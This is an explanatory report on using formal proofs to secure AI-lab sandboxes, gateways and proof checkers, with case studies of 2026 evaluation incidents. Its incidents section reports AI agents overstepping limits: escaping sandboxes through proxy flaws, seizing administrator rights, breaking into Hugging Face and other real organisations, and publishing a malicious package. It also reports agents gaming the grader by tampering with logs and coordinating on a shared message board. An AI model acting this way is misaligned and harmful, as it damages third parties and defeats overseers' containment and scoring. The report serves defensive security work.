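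The result closest to a compiler is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs directly. In the same project as the OSS-Verify proofs, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and used the automated verifier Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of Python. OpenNET reports that the researchers then ran over 1.7 million randomly generated programs on it and on CPython, the standard interpreter. The results agreed for 99.95 per cent of the programs and differed for roughly 850, because of special cases the researchers already knew about. Irving's caveat applies here because Python has no official mathematical definition to prove an interpreter against. Someone has to write one, and only a comparison with CPython can show whether it describes the language people use.

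### Threads and servers

Neither OSS-Verify nor Zellic covers multithreaded programs. When threads share memory, the result can depend on the order in which their steps run. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A proof has to cover all of them, usually through rules about which thread may access which data and when. The CertiKOS developers did this for a kernel years ago, so formal verification can handle concurrency, but concurrency makes every lemma harder to state.

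AI systems are already useful for finding such errors. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads development of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. He asked Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes, some for race conditions, which are errors that depend on timing.

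Of these projects, this one comes closest to an agent harness, and the result is impressive for the effort. But Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, point out that a fully automatic run like this finds bugs but doesn't establish that the code is correct. The model proves properties of its own mathematical version of the software, and the real code may behave differently.

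A proof about a model of a program applies to the code only if a second proof shows that the two match. In category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, a blockchain company describes using Rocq to check whether accounts on its network always hold enough money to pay their fees. It started before anyone had written the code and found the first bug within a few weeks, while still modelling the design. It later proved that the C++ function that performs the check is equivalent to the model. One function is still a small part of a networked service, which has to handle many clients at once, survive lost connections and keep running.

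An egress gateway falls between these cases. One part reads a request and decides whether to forward it. Much like a parser, it takes in bytes and returns a yes or no. Given a specification, the methods of October 2026 should be able to verify it for hundreds or a few thousand dollars. The part that serves thousands of sandboxes at once uses threads and network connections and runs for a long time, and there is no published cost for verifying software like that.

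### The work left for people

Choosing what to prove now takes a larger share of the effort. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on it for centuries. OSS-Verify avoided the choice by using existing tests. Neither shortcut is available for an agent harness, so someone has to decide what the model may do with each tool.

Even when AI drafts the specification, people have to review it. Lim and colleagues checked all 29 of their generated test programs by hand. They report that a light inspection was enough and that they never had to rewrite one. But they left out OpenSSL and another encryption library, Mbed TLS, because each offers more than 2,000 functions, and a test program covering them would be too long to review properly. The amount people could review therefore limited the project's scope before the cost of proofs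 became a factor.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* gives a rare estimate of the human time required. The company used Claude to verify the mathematics in its own paper on a system called VEIL. This took one to two times as long as writing the paper and uncovered a bug. Claude took no shortcuts that the team could find. The problems were in the trusted part of the formalization, where a mistake had made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim. The team found most problems of this kind only after building a tool for reviewing the statements, and it recommends building one early.

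Modelling the environment also takes people, at least for now. OSS-Verify depends on models of RISC-V and Linux, and Zellic had to produce a new one for x86. A laboratory that wanted to verify the software on its AI chips would need a model of those chips, and the chipmakers would probably have to help. Such a model takes a lot of work to produce but almost none to reuse, which favours components that many laboratories share over components each writes for itself.

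## What can still go wrong in software that has been proved correct?

Software that has been proved correct can still behave incorrectly if the proof uses a wrong model of the processor, the specification omits something important, other parts of the system have no proof, or the proof checker has a bug.

### Specifications that omit something

IronFleet is a verified library that keeps copies of a service on several servers in agreement. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so if a client asks the service to add 1 to a counter, the servers have to ignore the second copy. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers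 answered that they had known about the gap and that applications could filter out duplicates themselves. An application whose author didn't know to do this could count some requests twice.

Sabotaging a program in this way tests its specification with little effort. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that automatically disables parts of Dafny programs to see whether they still verify. According to *DafnyCert* (2026), a similar effort, IronSpec, found ten specification errors in six verified Dafny systems, and each error let an incorrect program pass verification. A laboratory could delete the line of code in its egress gateway that resolves ".." in addresses and check that the proof fails.

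A specification can also demand too much. AI agents audited the 43 tasks in *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software, and found 38 defects across nine of them. Each defect was a requirement that the reference program violated or that no program could meet. Such errors waste work but are seldom dangerous, because the proof fails.

An impossible assumption is much more dangerous, because anything follows from it. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI system had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. A proof about a proxy would have a milder form of this flaw if it assumed every request was well formed, since the proxy could then do anything with a malformed one.

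Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. So about a third of the statements that compiled meant something else.

### Wrong assumptions about hardware

According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, which the developers reviewed by hand, are correct. They also assume that the processor works as the developers' model predicts and that the kernel manages its caches properly.

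For an AI laboratory, the most awkward assumption is that devices will not overwrite the kernel. GPUs and network cards can read and write memory without going through the processor, so a faulty driver could make one overwrite the kernel. The seL4 developers therefore require anyone who uses such a device to verify its driver too. Many processors have a unit that limits which memory each device can reach, but the guarantee then depends on that unit working and being configured correctly.

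The compiler CompCert was proved correct using a model of the processor that was wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. CompCert sometimes produced a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432, although the instruction has room only for numbers down to −32,768. The proof was valid because the mathematical description of PowerPC set no limit on the number. In this case the assembler, which turns instructions into bytes, rejected the result. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) reports a later error of the same kind, in which CompCert's model of two operations omitted the fact that they overwrite certain registers.

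The 2026 proofs about machine code no longer depend on the compiler, but they do depend on models like these. A laboratory can at least test such a model by running random instructions on the real chip and comparing the results with the model's.

### Side channels

A side channel leaks information through something the proof's model of the machine leaves out, such as time. Suppose a program reads one of two memory locations, depending on a secret bit. The processor keeps the contents of that location in a fast cache. A second program on the same machine can then time its own reads to work out which location the first program read, and so learn the secret bit, without reading any forbidden memory. The seL4 developers acknowledge that their confidentiality proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not timing.

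The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, used this effect against most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts the outcome of a check, such as whether a position lies within an array, and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in the cache. A program that provably never reads outside its array can therefore still leak data stored outside it.

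How much a timing channel matters depends on the size of the secret. A channel that leaks 1,000 bits a second would reveal a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second and a page of a customer's text in under a minute. At the same rate, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years to leak, so slow timing channels mainly threaten credentials and customer data.

### Unverified code at the edges

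Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16, of which eleven were in or around the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They found none in the protocols that keep the servers in agreement, which are notoriously hard to get right and were the main subject of the proofs.

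One of Verdi's bugs would be serious in an agent harness. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't escape them in the client's data. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first, and the server would run both. A harness that pastes unescaped sandbox output into a command has the same weakness.

In another case, code generated from a verified function crashed. The function called itself once for every missing log entry, so the program ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't cover memory use. Two of the bugs in the verification tools were worse, because they could make a tool accept an incorrect program.

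The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are a small sample. But IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its connecting layer, and tests of CompCert gave a similar result. Yang and colleagues found six errors in CompCert's unverified front end that silently produced wrong programs. One made the compiler treat −1 as greater than 1. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong-code errors in the verified optimisation passes, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) reports that the developers of that platform, which uses CompCert, strictly avoid the compiler's unproven extensions.

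A 2026 test of AI-written verified software fits the same pattern. Ten AI agents had built and verified lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude ran 105 million tests on it without knowing that it was verified. Claude found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every compiled Lean program. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader, which had no proof.

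| Systems tested | Bugs in what the proof covers | In unverified code | In the specification or processor model | In tools or runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The CompCert row leaves out a few cases in which the compiler crashed. CompCert's theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so a crash does not contradict it. A sandbox with a theorem of this form could be secure and still stop working during a test.

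Encryption libraries have had similar problems. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two partly verified libraries and places nine of them in unverified code. One, a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in Signal. Cryspen, which makes the libraries, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that bugs had repeatedly appeared in unverified wrappers and interfaces while large verified components stayed free of them. Despite their public dispute, the two sides largely agree about where bugs tend to be. Kobeissi's main complaint is that users couldn't tell where the verified part ended. In a second paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi adds that the tool that translates the Rust code for the proof can change the code's meaning, which weakens the guarantee even for the verified part.

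### Errors in the proof checker

Proof checkers can have bugs of their own. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq, which checks CompCert's proofs. They thought it highly unlikely that any of these had affected CompCert, because its developers would have had to exploit a bug by accident without anyone noticing. This argument is weaker for proofs by AI systems. A model that tries thousands of odd approaches is more likely to hit on a bug, and if its training rewards any proof the checker accepts, it will learn to exploit the bugs it finds.

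Lean had several such bugs in the summer of 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. The kernel had skipped a check on certain parts of data-type definitions. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to their report on the bug, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

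A second, independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof (Openwall, 2026). Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but it had a different one, and a single file can exploit both (Lean, 2026). Two checkers therefore protect less against a deliberate attack than against an accidental error.

In August, the developers fixed another bug in the kernel, which uses hashes, short numbers computed from expressions. A file in which different expressions had the same hash made the kernel construct a faulty rule for proofs by induction. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows that kernels rejected the file when they constructed the rule independently. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more bugs of this kind because AI systems are so good at exploiting them.

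*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that came with Lean by October. A single command rechecks a proof with all of them. One, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close human supervision. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that some mathematical objects make all the accepted statements true. No such objects could make "false" true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of "false", provided that set theory itself is consistent.

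The proof does not slow con-leche down. On Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, con-leche executes 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks all 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds, using eight threads. At that rate, the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take under nine minutes, though de Moura warns that the present way of passing proofs to external checkers does not scale to projects of that size.

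The consistency proof doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a running program. The developers therefore added con-ron, a version in Rust, and proved that it follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed. However, the four checkers aren't fully independent. According to Lean's page on lean4lean, another of the four, its developers derived it from the official kernel, and it probably shares some of the same bugs. None of this directly helps seL4 or the proofs about open-source libraries, because they use Isabelle and Rocq.

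Some false proofs don't need a kernel bug. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits exploited a disagreement between Lean's definition of a text operation and the compiled code for it. The definition gave an empty result, but the compiled code returned a whole sentence. Lean lets users settle a proof step by running compiled code, so the company could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one and derive Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction. The trick is visible in Lean's list of the theorem's assumptions, which includes trust in the compiler.

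### Worthless theorems that pass every check

Proof checkers cannot reveal a misleading definition, however many are used. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents six deceptive Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Standard checks expose three of the six. Two rely on extra assumptions, which Lean lists, and one turns the kernel off, which a recheck detects. The other three pass every check, including one by the independent checker nanoda.

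A theorem can be true as defined and still deceive anyone who doesn't read the definitions, as three examples show. The first proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only member is 0, so both sides equal 0. The second gets the same result by redefining the plus sign to add an extra 1. The third "proves" that 1 is prime by leaving out the condition that primes must be at least 2.

The same could happen with a sandbox. Suppose there is a proof that its gateway sends requests only to hosts on an approved list. If the definition of "on the list" compares only the first few letters of each name, the theorem is still true, but the gateway is insecure because it also allows unapproved hosts whose names start with the same letters. The faulty definition might be a single line that nobody thinks to read among millions of lines of proof.

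Having several AI systems review the definitions would help, but less than it might seem, because they could all miss the same error. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a paper on an experiment in which AI agents built verified checkers, points out that using different proof-checking kernels limits the errors two proofs can share, but that nothing comparable limits shared errors in specifications and reviews.

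### Can proofs make AI safe?

Some researchers want proofs to cover AI systems' effects on the world as well as the software that runs them. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, for example, proposed that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans.

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs need a complete set of rules to start from, and physics, chemistry and biology don't have one. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees.

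Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar case from experience with a widely used testing tool. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. If a proof relies on a model of the world, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the DNA part of the proposal demands a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software written by AI, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Machine learning will still outperform ordinary software at many tasks, and running an advice-only tool in a loop turns it into an agent.

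Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but concluded that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that a proof is possible. He argued that engineering fields already have precise models, and that experiments tie those models to physics. He also cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, which has happened. When another commenter asked whether this meant proving that something like a human brain would always act safely, he replied that the aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI.

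Most of the objections are much weaker for infrastructure. The size of an AI model's weights doesn't matter, because a proof about a sandbox holds whatever the program inside does. Gaps in our knowledge of biology don't matter either, because a kernel deals with instructions and memory, and chip designers have written down the rules for those. The objection about world models still applies, as the PowerPC error and Spectre show, but a laboratory can compare a processor model with the real chip millions of times a day, which nobody can do with a model of the human body. Hatfield-Dodds is also right that proofs about infrastructure are no substitute for making the AI model itself safe.

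Omohundro's idea of infrastructure also includes social mechanisms that AI systems cannot manipulate. The objections apply in full to these mechanisms, because nobody has a specification of manipulation.

A proof can establish that an egress gateway sends requests only to approved hosts, but not that the requests do no harm there. One critic of Omohundro gave the example of a program whose innocent-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe that database and every other system the program could reach. A laboratory avoids this problem if it blocks all traffic, but not if it approves even one host.

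### What a proved sandbox would guarantee

Keles recommends that people stop calling software "formally verified" and state which properties they verified. Suppose a laboratory had proofs for its isolation layer and for the filter in its egress gateway. If the hardware behaved as modelled and the settings were right, the proofs would guarantee that:

- code in the sandbox cannot read or change memory, files or devices outside its allotment, whatever commands the model sends
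- no input can exploit a buffer overflow or similar error in the verified code
- requests leave only for the hosts, and only in the forms, that the specification allows
- all of this also holds for more capable models that nobody has built yet.

They would not guarantee that:

- the specification forbids everything the laboratory wants to forbid
- the settings are still right after someone edits them
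- secrets cannot leak through timing
- GPUs and other devices with direct access to memory leave the kernel alone, unless their drivers are verified or the hardware confines them
- the harness, the grader and the logs are free of flaws
- an approved request is harmless or contains no stolen data
- the people who read the model's output will not do something unwise because of it.

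## Which parts of these systems have failed so far?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that models had acted against real people or organisations on the internet during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in a program that was supposed to limit their internet access. Anthropic's and Meta's models used an internet connection that should have been closed, while AISI had allowed internet access on purpose.

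### OpenAI's package proxy

OpenAI's technical report on its July incident describes tests in which each run had its own container and no direct internet connection. Containers fetched software packages through OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package proxy made by JFrog. The proxy was online, so a single flaw in it could give internet access to every container that could reach it.

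Agents first got out this way on 26 May, through a flaw in how the proxy forwarded requests. On 26 June, they used a flaw in how it handled logins to gain administrator access. OpenAI's staff found the administrator-level break-in only after the agents' traffic had crashed the proxy on 4 July. The staff rebuilt the proxy, blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed the tests on 7 July. Less than two days after the rebuilt proxy came online, agents reached the internet again through another, previously unknown flaw. By 13 July they had exploited two more. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points out that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities.

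Much of the damage then came from exposed credentials. Users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had accidentally published their login credentials, and one agent found 14 of them in a single public dataset. Agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production workers and copy four private code repositories.

The isolation layer failed too. On 9 July, two agents independently took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and the agent got out only through the proxy. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a server that ran the proxy. The same day, a different model regained administrator rights with a signing key earlier agents had left in a part of the proxy's storage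 that anyone could read.

The agents also attacked the grader. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what three investigators from the evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found when they examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Within four hours, the agents developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, partly by tampering with logs. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

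### A connection that should have been closed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Irregular, a company that tests models for several laboratories, had built the test environments. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

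No isolation software broke in these incidents. Claude reached the internet through an open path and got into the organisations' systems through basic weaknesses, such as bad passwords. In the most damaging case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. An egress gateway that allowed downloads but no uploads would have stopped Claude from publishing the package.

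The first search missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in another test by the same partner. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. Anthropic also partly retracted its July explanation that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. But it still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been "isolated from the internet as intended".

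Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Irregular told Reuters that the model had not escaped from a sandbox and that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had disclosed, according to The News. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore places the problem in the supply chain for evaluations, where one company's mistake can affect several laboratories. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal containment requirements.

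BTW Media warns against turning Anthropic's numbers into a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, test and configuration. Six runs out of 141,006 would be about one in 23,500, and the next case shows how misleading that rate could be.

### Access granted on purpose

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. They occurred in ten of the runs, or 8 per cent. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project, but the human maintainer refused it.

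The virtual machines that AISI used as a sandbox did not fail, and none of the agents tried to break out of them. The agents didn't need to, because AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

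AISI already used detailed controls on network access in its other evaluations and is now adding such controls to its cyber ranges, the simulated networks it uses for hacking exercises. It had considered open access an acceptable risk and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### What a proof would have excluded

The table lists twelve failures in these incidents and the kind of proof, if any, that would have ruled each one out. "Component" means a proof about one program, and "network policy" means a proof about everything that a sandbox can reach, directly or through other machines.

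| Where | Failure | Kind | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package proxy | Forwarded forbidden requests in May | Coding flaw | Component |
| OpenAI's package proxy | Gave ordinary users administrator rights | Coding flaw | Component |
| OpenAI's package proxy | Forwarded forbidden requests after the rebuild | Coding flaw | Component |
| OpenAI's package proxy | Stored outside software under a trusted name | Coding flaw | Component |
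| OpenAI's package proxy | Ran code that arrived in a package | Coding flaw | Component |
| Linux kernel at OpenAI | Let a program take over the server | Coding flaw | Component |
| OpenAI's package proxy | Let separate runs exchange messages and files | Design or configuration | Network policy |
| OpenAI's web cache | Passed on requests that changed outside sites | Design or configuration | Network policy |
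| Irregular's test environment | Was connected to the internet | Design or configuration | Network policy |
| AISI's cyber range | Allowed agents to act on the open internet | Design or configuration | None |
| OpenAI's package proxy | Held a signing key that any run could read | Exposed credential | Network policy |
| Hugging Face and another service | Users had published their credentials | Exposed credential | None |

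By this count, proofs of components would have ruled out six of the twelve failures. Only a proof of the network policy would have ruled out another four, and no proof would have ruled out the remaining two. The table omits flaws in the victims' own software and the takeover of the virtual machines on 9 July, for which OpenAI's account gives no cause. It also omits later disclosures, such as an OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare system. After that breach, Willison notes, OpenAI added monitoring so that staff can stop training when a model goes online without permission.

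Counting incidents gives a very different result. Of the seven incidents, one was at OpenAI, four at Anthropic, one at Meta and one at AISI. A proof of a component would have mattered in one incident and a proof of the network policy in five others, but neither would have mattered in AISI's. Those five are weak evidence that configuration fails most often, because they all originated in one company's test environments. Five of OpenAI's six coding flaws were likewise in a single product. The seven incidents therefore amount to three separate examples: a program with many flaws, a connection left open by mistake and a connection opened deliberately.

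In principle, a proof could have ruled out each of the six coding flaws. But Artifactory is a large commercial product, and nobody has verified anything like it. The Linux flaw was already public, so an update would probably have removed it far more cheaply than a proof.

A proof of the network policy would start from a list of every machine and service and the connections allowed between them. Suppose one rule lets the sandbox connect to the package proxy, and another lets the proxy connect to the internet. Each rule looks reasonable, but together they give the sandbox a path to the internet. A program that follows every chain of allowed connections would find that path. The laboratory would then have to remove one of the two connections or prove that the proxy forwards only permitted package requests.

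If OpenAI had removed the proxy's internet connection, the agents might still have taken over the proxy, but taking it over would not have been enough to put them online. The same analysis would have found the open path in Irregular's environment, as long as the list described the actual connections and not the ones people believed existed. The proof would also have to cover who can change the rules. On 19 July, agents with administrator rights created new entry points from the internet to OpenAI's research network, which would have made any earlier proof about that network obsolete.

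A proof can't establish which files contain secrets, but a rule that no run may read what another run left behind would have kept the signing key from the second model. The same rule would have prevented the agents' message board, which they built without exploiting any flaw, using a shared login that OpenAI had given them to fetch packages.

No proof about OpenAI's own systems would have removed the credentials that other people had published. A verified login system accepts a stolen password because the password is correct. Similarly, in AISI's case, a proof could only have shown that the network did what AISI had decided it should do.

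Proofs also would not have fixed faulty test tasks, which give a persistent model a reason to try to break out of its sandbox. At three of the four organisations, agents went out of bounds after meeting tasks that were impossible or seemed to be. OpenAI's test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 account for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of Anthropic's runs went wrong when Claude couldn't reach its intended target, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution.

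All these failures happened in evaluation stacks. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products, so the incidents provide little evidence about flaws in the deployment stack or how well laboratories protect their weights.

### The price of breaking into a hardened network

How much these flaws matter depends on how easily an attacker can find them. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Earlier networks contained a weakness for the model to find, but according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this one has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing and building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

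The table gives the results reported by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time (hours) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models cost roughly $10 an hour, and the newer one was cheaper because it finished faster. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, was one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. The other, an unreleased research model of similar size, carried out most of the attack.

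The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models had no safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, the company behind the misconfigured environments, also found that the older of the two successful models could not break into fully hardened targets. A company network also has more places for a mistake than a sandbox, because it has many users, machines and passwords.

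Even so, $168 is very little. If each attempt cost $168 and a defence stopped 999 of every 1,000 independent attempts, an attacker would spend about $168,000 on average for one success, which a criminal group or a government could easily afford. During an evaluation, the laboratory itself pays for the attempts. OpenAI's message board connected about 1,200 agents, and each could use what the others had found. Defences that only make flaws hard to find are therefore losing value quickly, while a proof that a component has no such flaw keeps its value however many attempts an attacker makes.

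### Would ordinary security engineering have been enough?

Many security engineers would say that OpenAI didn't need proofs in July. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI had not designed its sandbox for hostile code. Every agent could reach the same proxy, which was connected to the internet, and many logged in to it as the same user. Horatau considers this a classic failure to separate systems. Browser developers, by contrast, have long assumed that attackers will eventually break their sandboxes, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

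OpenAI's handling of the warnings supports this view. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to agents using the proxy as a message board and a route to other systems, but the person on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. If OpenAI had stopped the test that day and kept it stopped, its agents could not have broken into Hugging Face two weeks later.

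OpenAI's repairs were mostly ordinary too. It removed the proxy from the research environment, moved risky code into virtual machines, added a second, independent layer of network controls, and expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. None of these measures required a proof. OpenAI says the new monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

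The usual reply is that the agents exploited a flaw nobody knew about. Fortune (2026) reported that it was a zero-day, so JFrog had no fix available when the agents used it, and that JFrog has since fixed it. Installing updates promptly would not have removed the flaw in time. The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result, as summarised in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, was to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours. Only the first measure helps against an unknown flaw.

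But the reply shows only that better patching would not have been enough. Horatau's argument is about design, and a good design limits what an attacker gains from an unknown flaw. If OpenAI had loaded the proxy with packages in advance and then disconnected it, the same flaw would not have given an attacker a way out. When a test needs packages that nobody can predict, a laboratory has to keep a component connected and trust its code. OpenAI tried to repair such a component by fixing known flaws, and the repair lasted less than two days.

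Ordinary engineering would probably have prevented the July attack and the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic says that carefully checking every internet path before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Trying to open a web page from inside the container would have taken seconds. The incidents cast doubt on whether organisations reliably do such things. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Irregular and AISI all employ people who know how to isolate a computer, but each ran dangerous tests without an ordinary precaution that it later adopted or recommended.

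## Which components are most worth verifying?

A laboratory that takes every ordinary precaution still has to trust some of its code, and it could never verify all of it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) found that a typical AI stack of 48 open-source projects pulls in 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code in total. At one person-year per thousand lines, roughly the rate for earlier proofs written by people, verifying all of it would take about 392,000 person-years. AI-written proofs like those from Anthropic cost far less, but somebody would still have to decide what each package must do.

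### A rule for choosing

A component deserves a proof if the model can easily reach it, a flaw in it would do great harm, and the proof is cheap. As a formula:

score = E × D / C

E is exposure, or how directly the model's text or code reaches the component. D is the damage a flaw in the component could cause. Both run from 1 to 5. A kernel that handles every system call from a sandbox has an exposure of 5, while a GPU driver that receives commands only from the inference server has an exposure of 2. Damage is 5 if a flaw could free the model or leak the weights, and 3 if it could only falsify a score.

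C is the expected cost of the proof over three years:

C = L × u × (1 + 3r)

L is the length of the code in thousands of lines. The factor u is 1 if a specification would be easy to write, 2 if parts of it are unclear, and 4 if nobody knows what it should contain. The last term covers upkeep, where r is the share of the proof that someone has to redo each year. One unit of C is very roughly one person-year for proofs written by hand.

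The part of an egress gateway that decides whether to forward a request might need 2,000 lines, with a clear specification and a fifth of the proof to redo each year. C is then 2 × 1 × 1.6, or 3.2. The model controls every request and a flaw could let the model reach the internet, so E and D are both 5 and the score is 25/3.2, or about 7.8.

| Component | L | E | D | u | r | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
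| Checker for the network policy | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| Egress gateway, deciding part | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Credential service | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Weight storage, release check | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Logs | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Small isolation kernel, such as seL4 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Grader | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 0.9 |
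| Firecracker | 50 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 250 | 0.08 |
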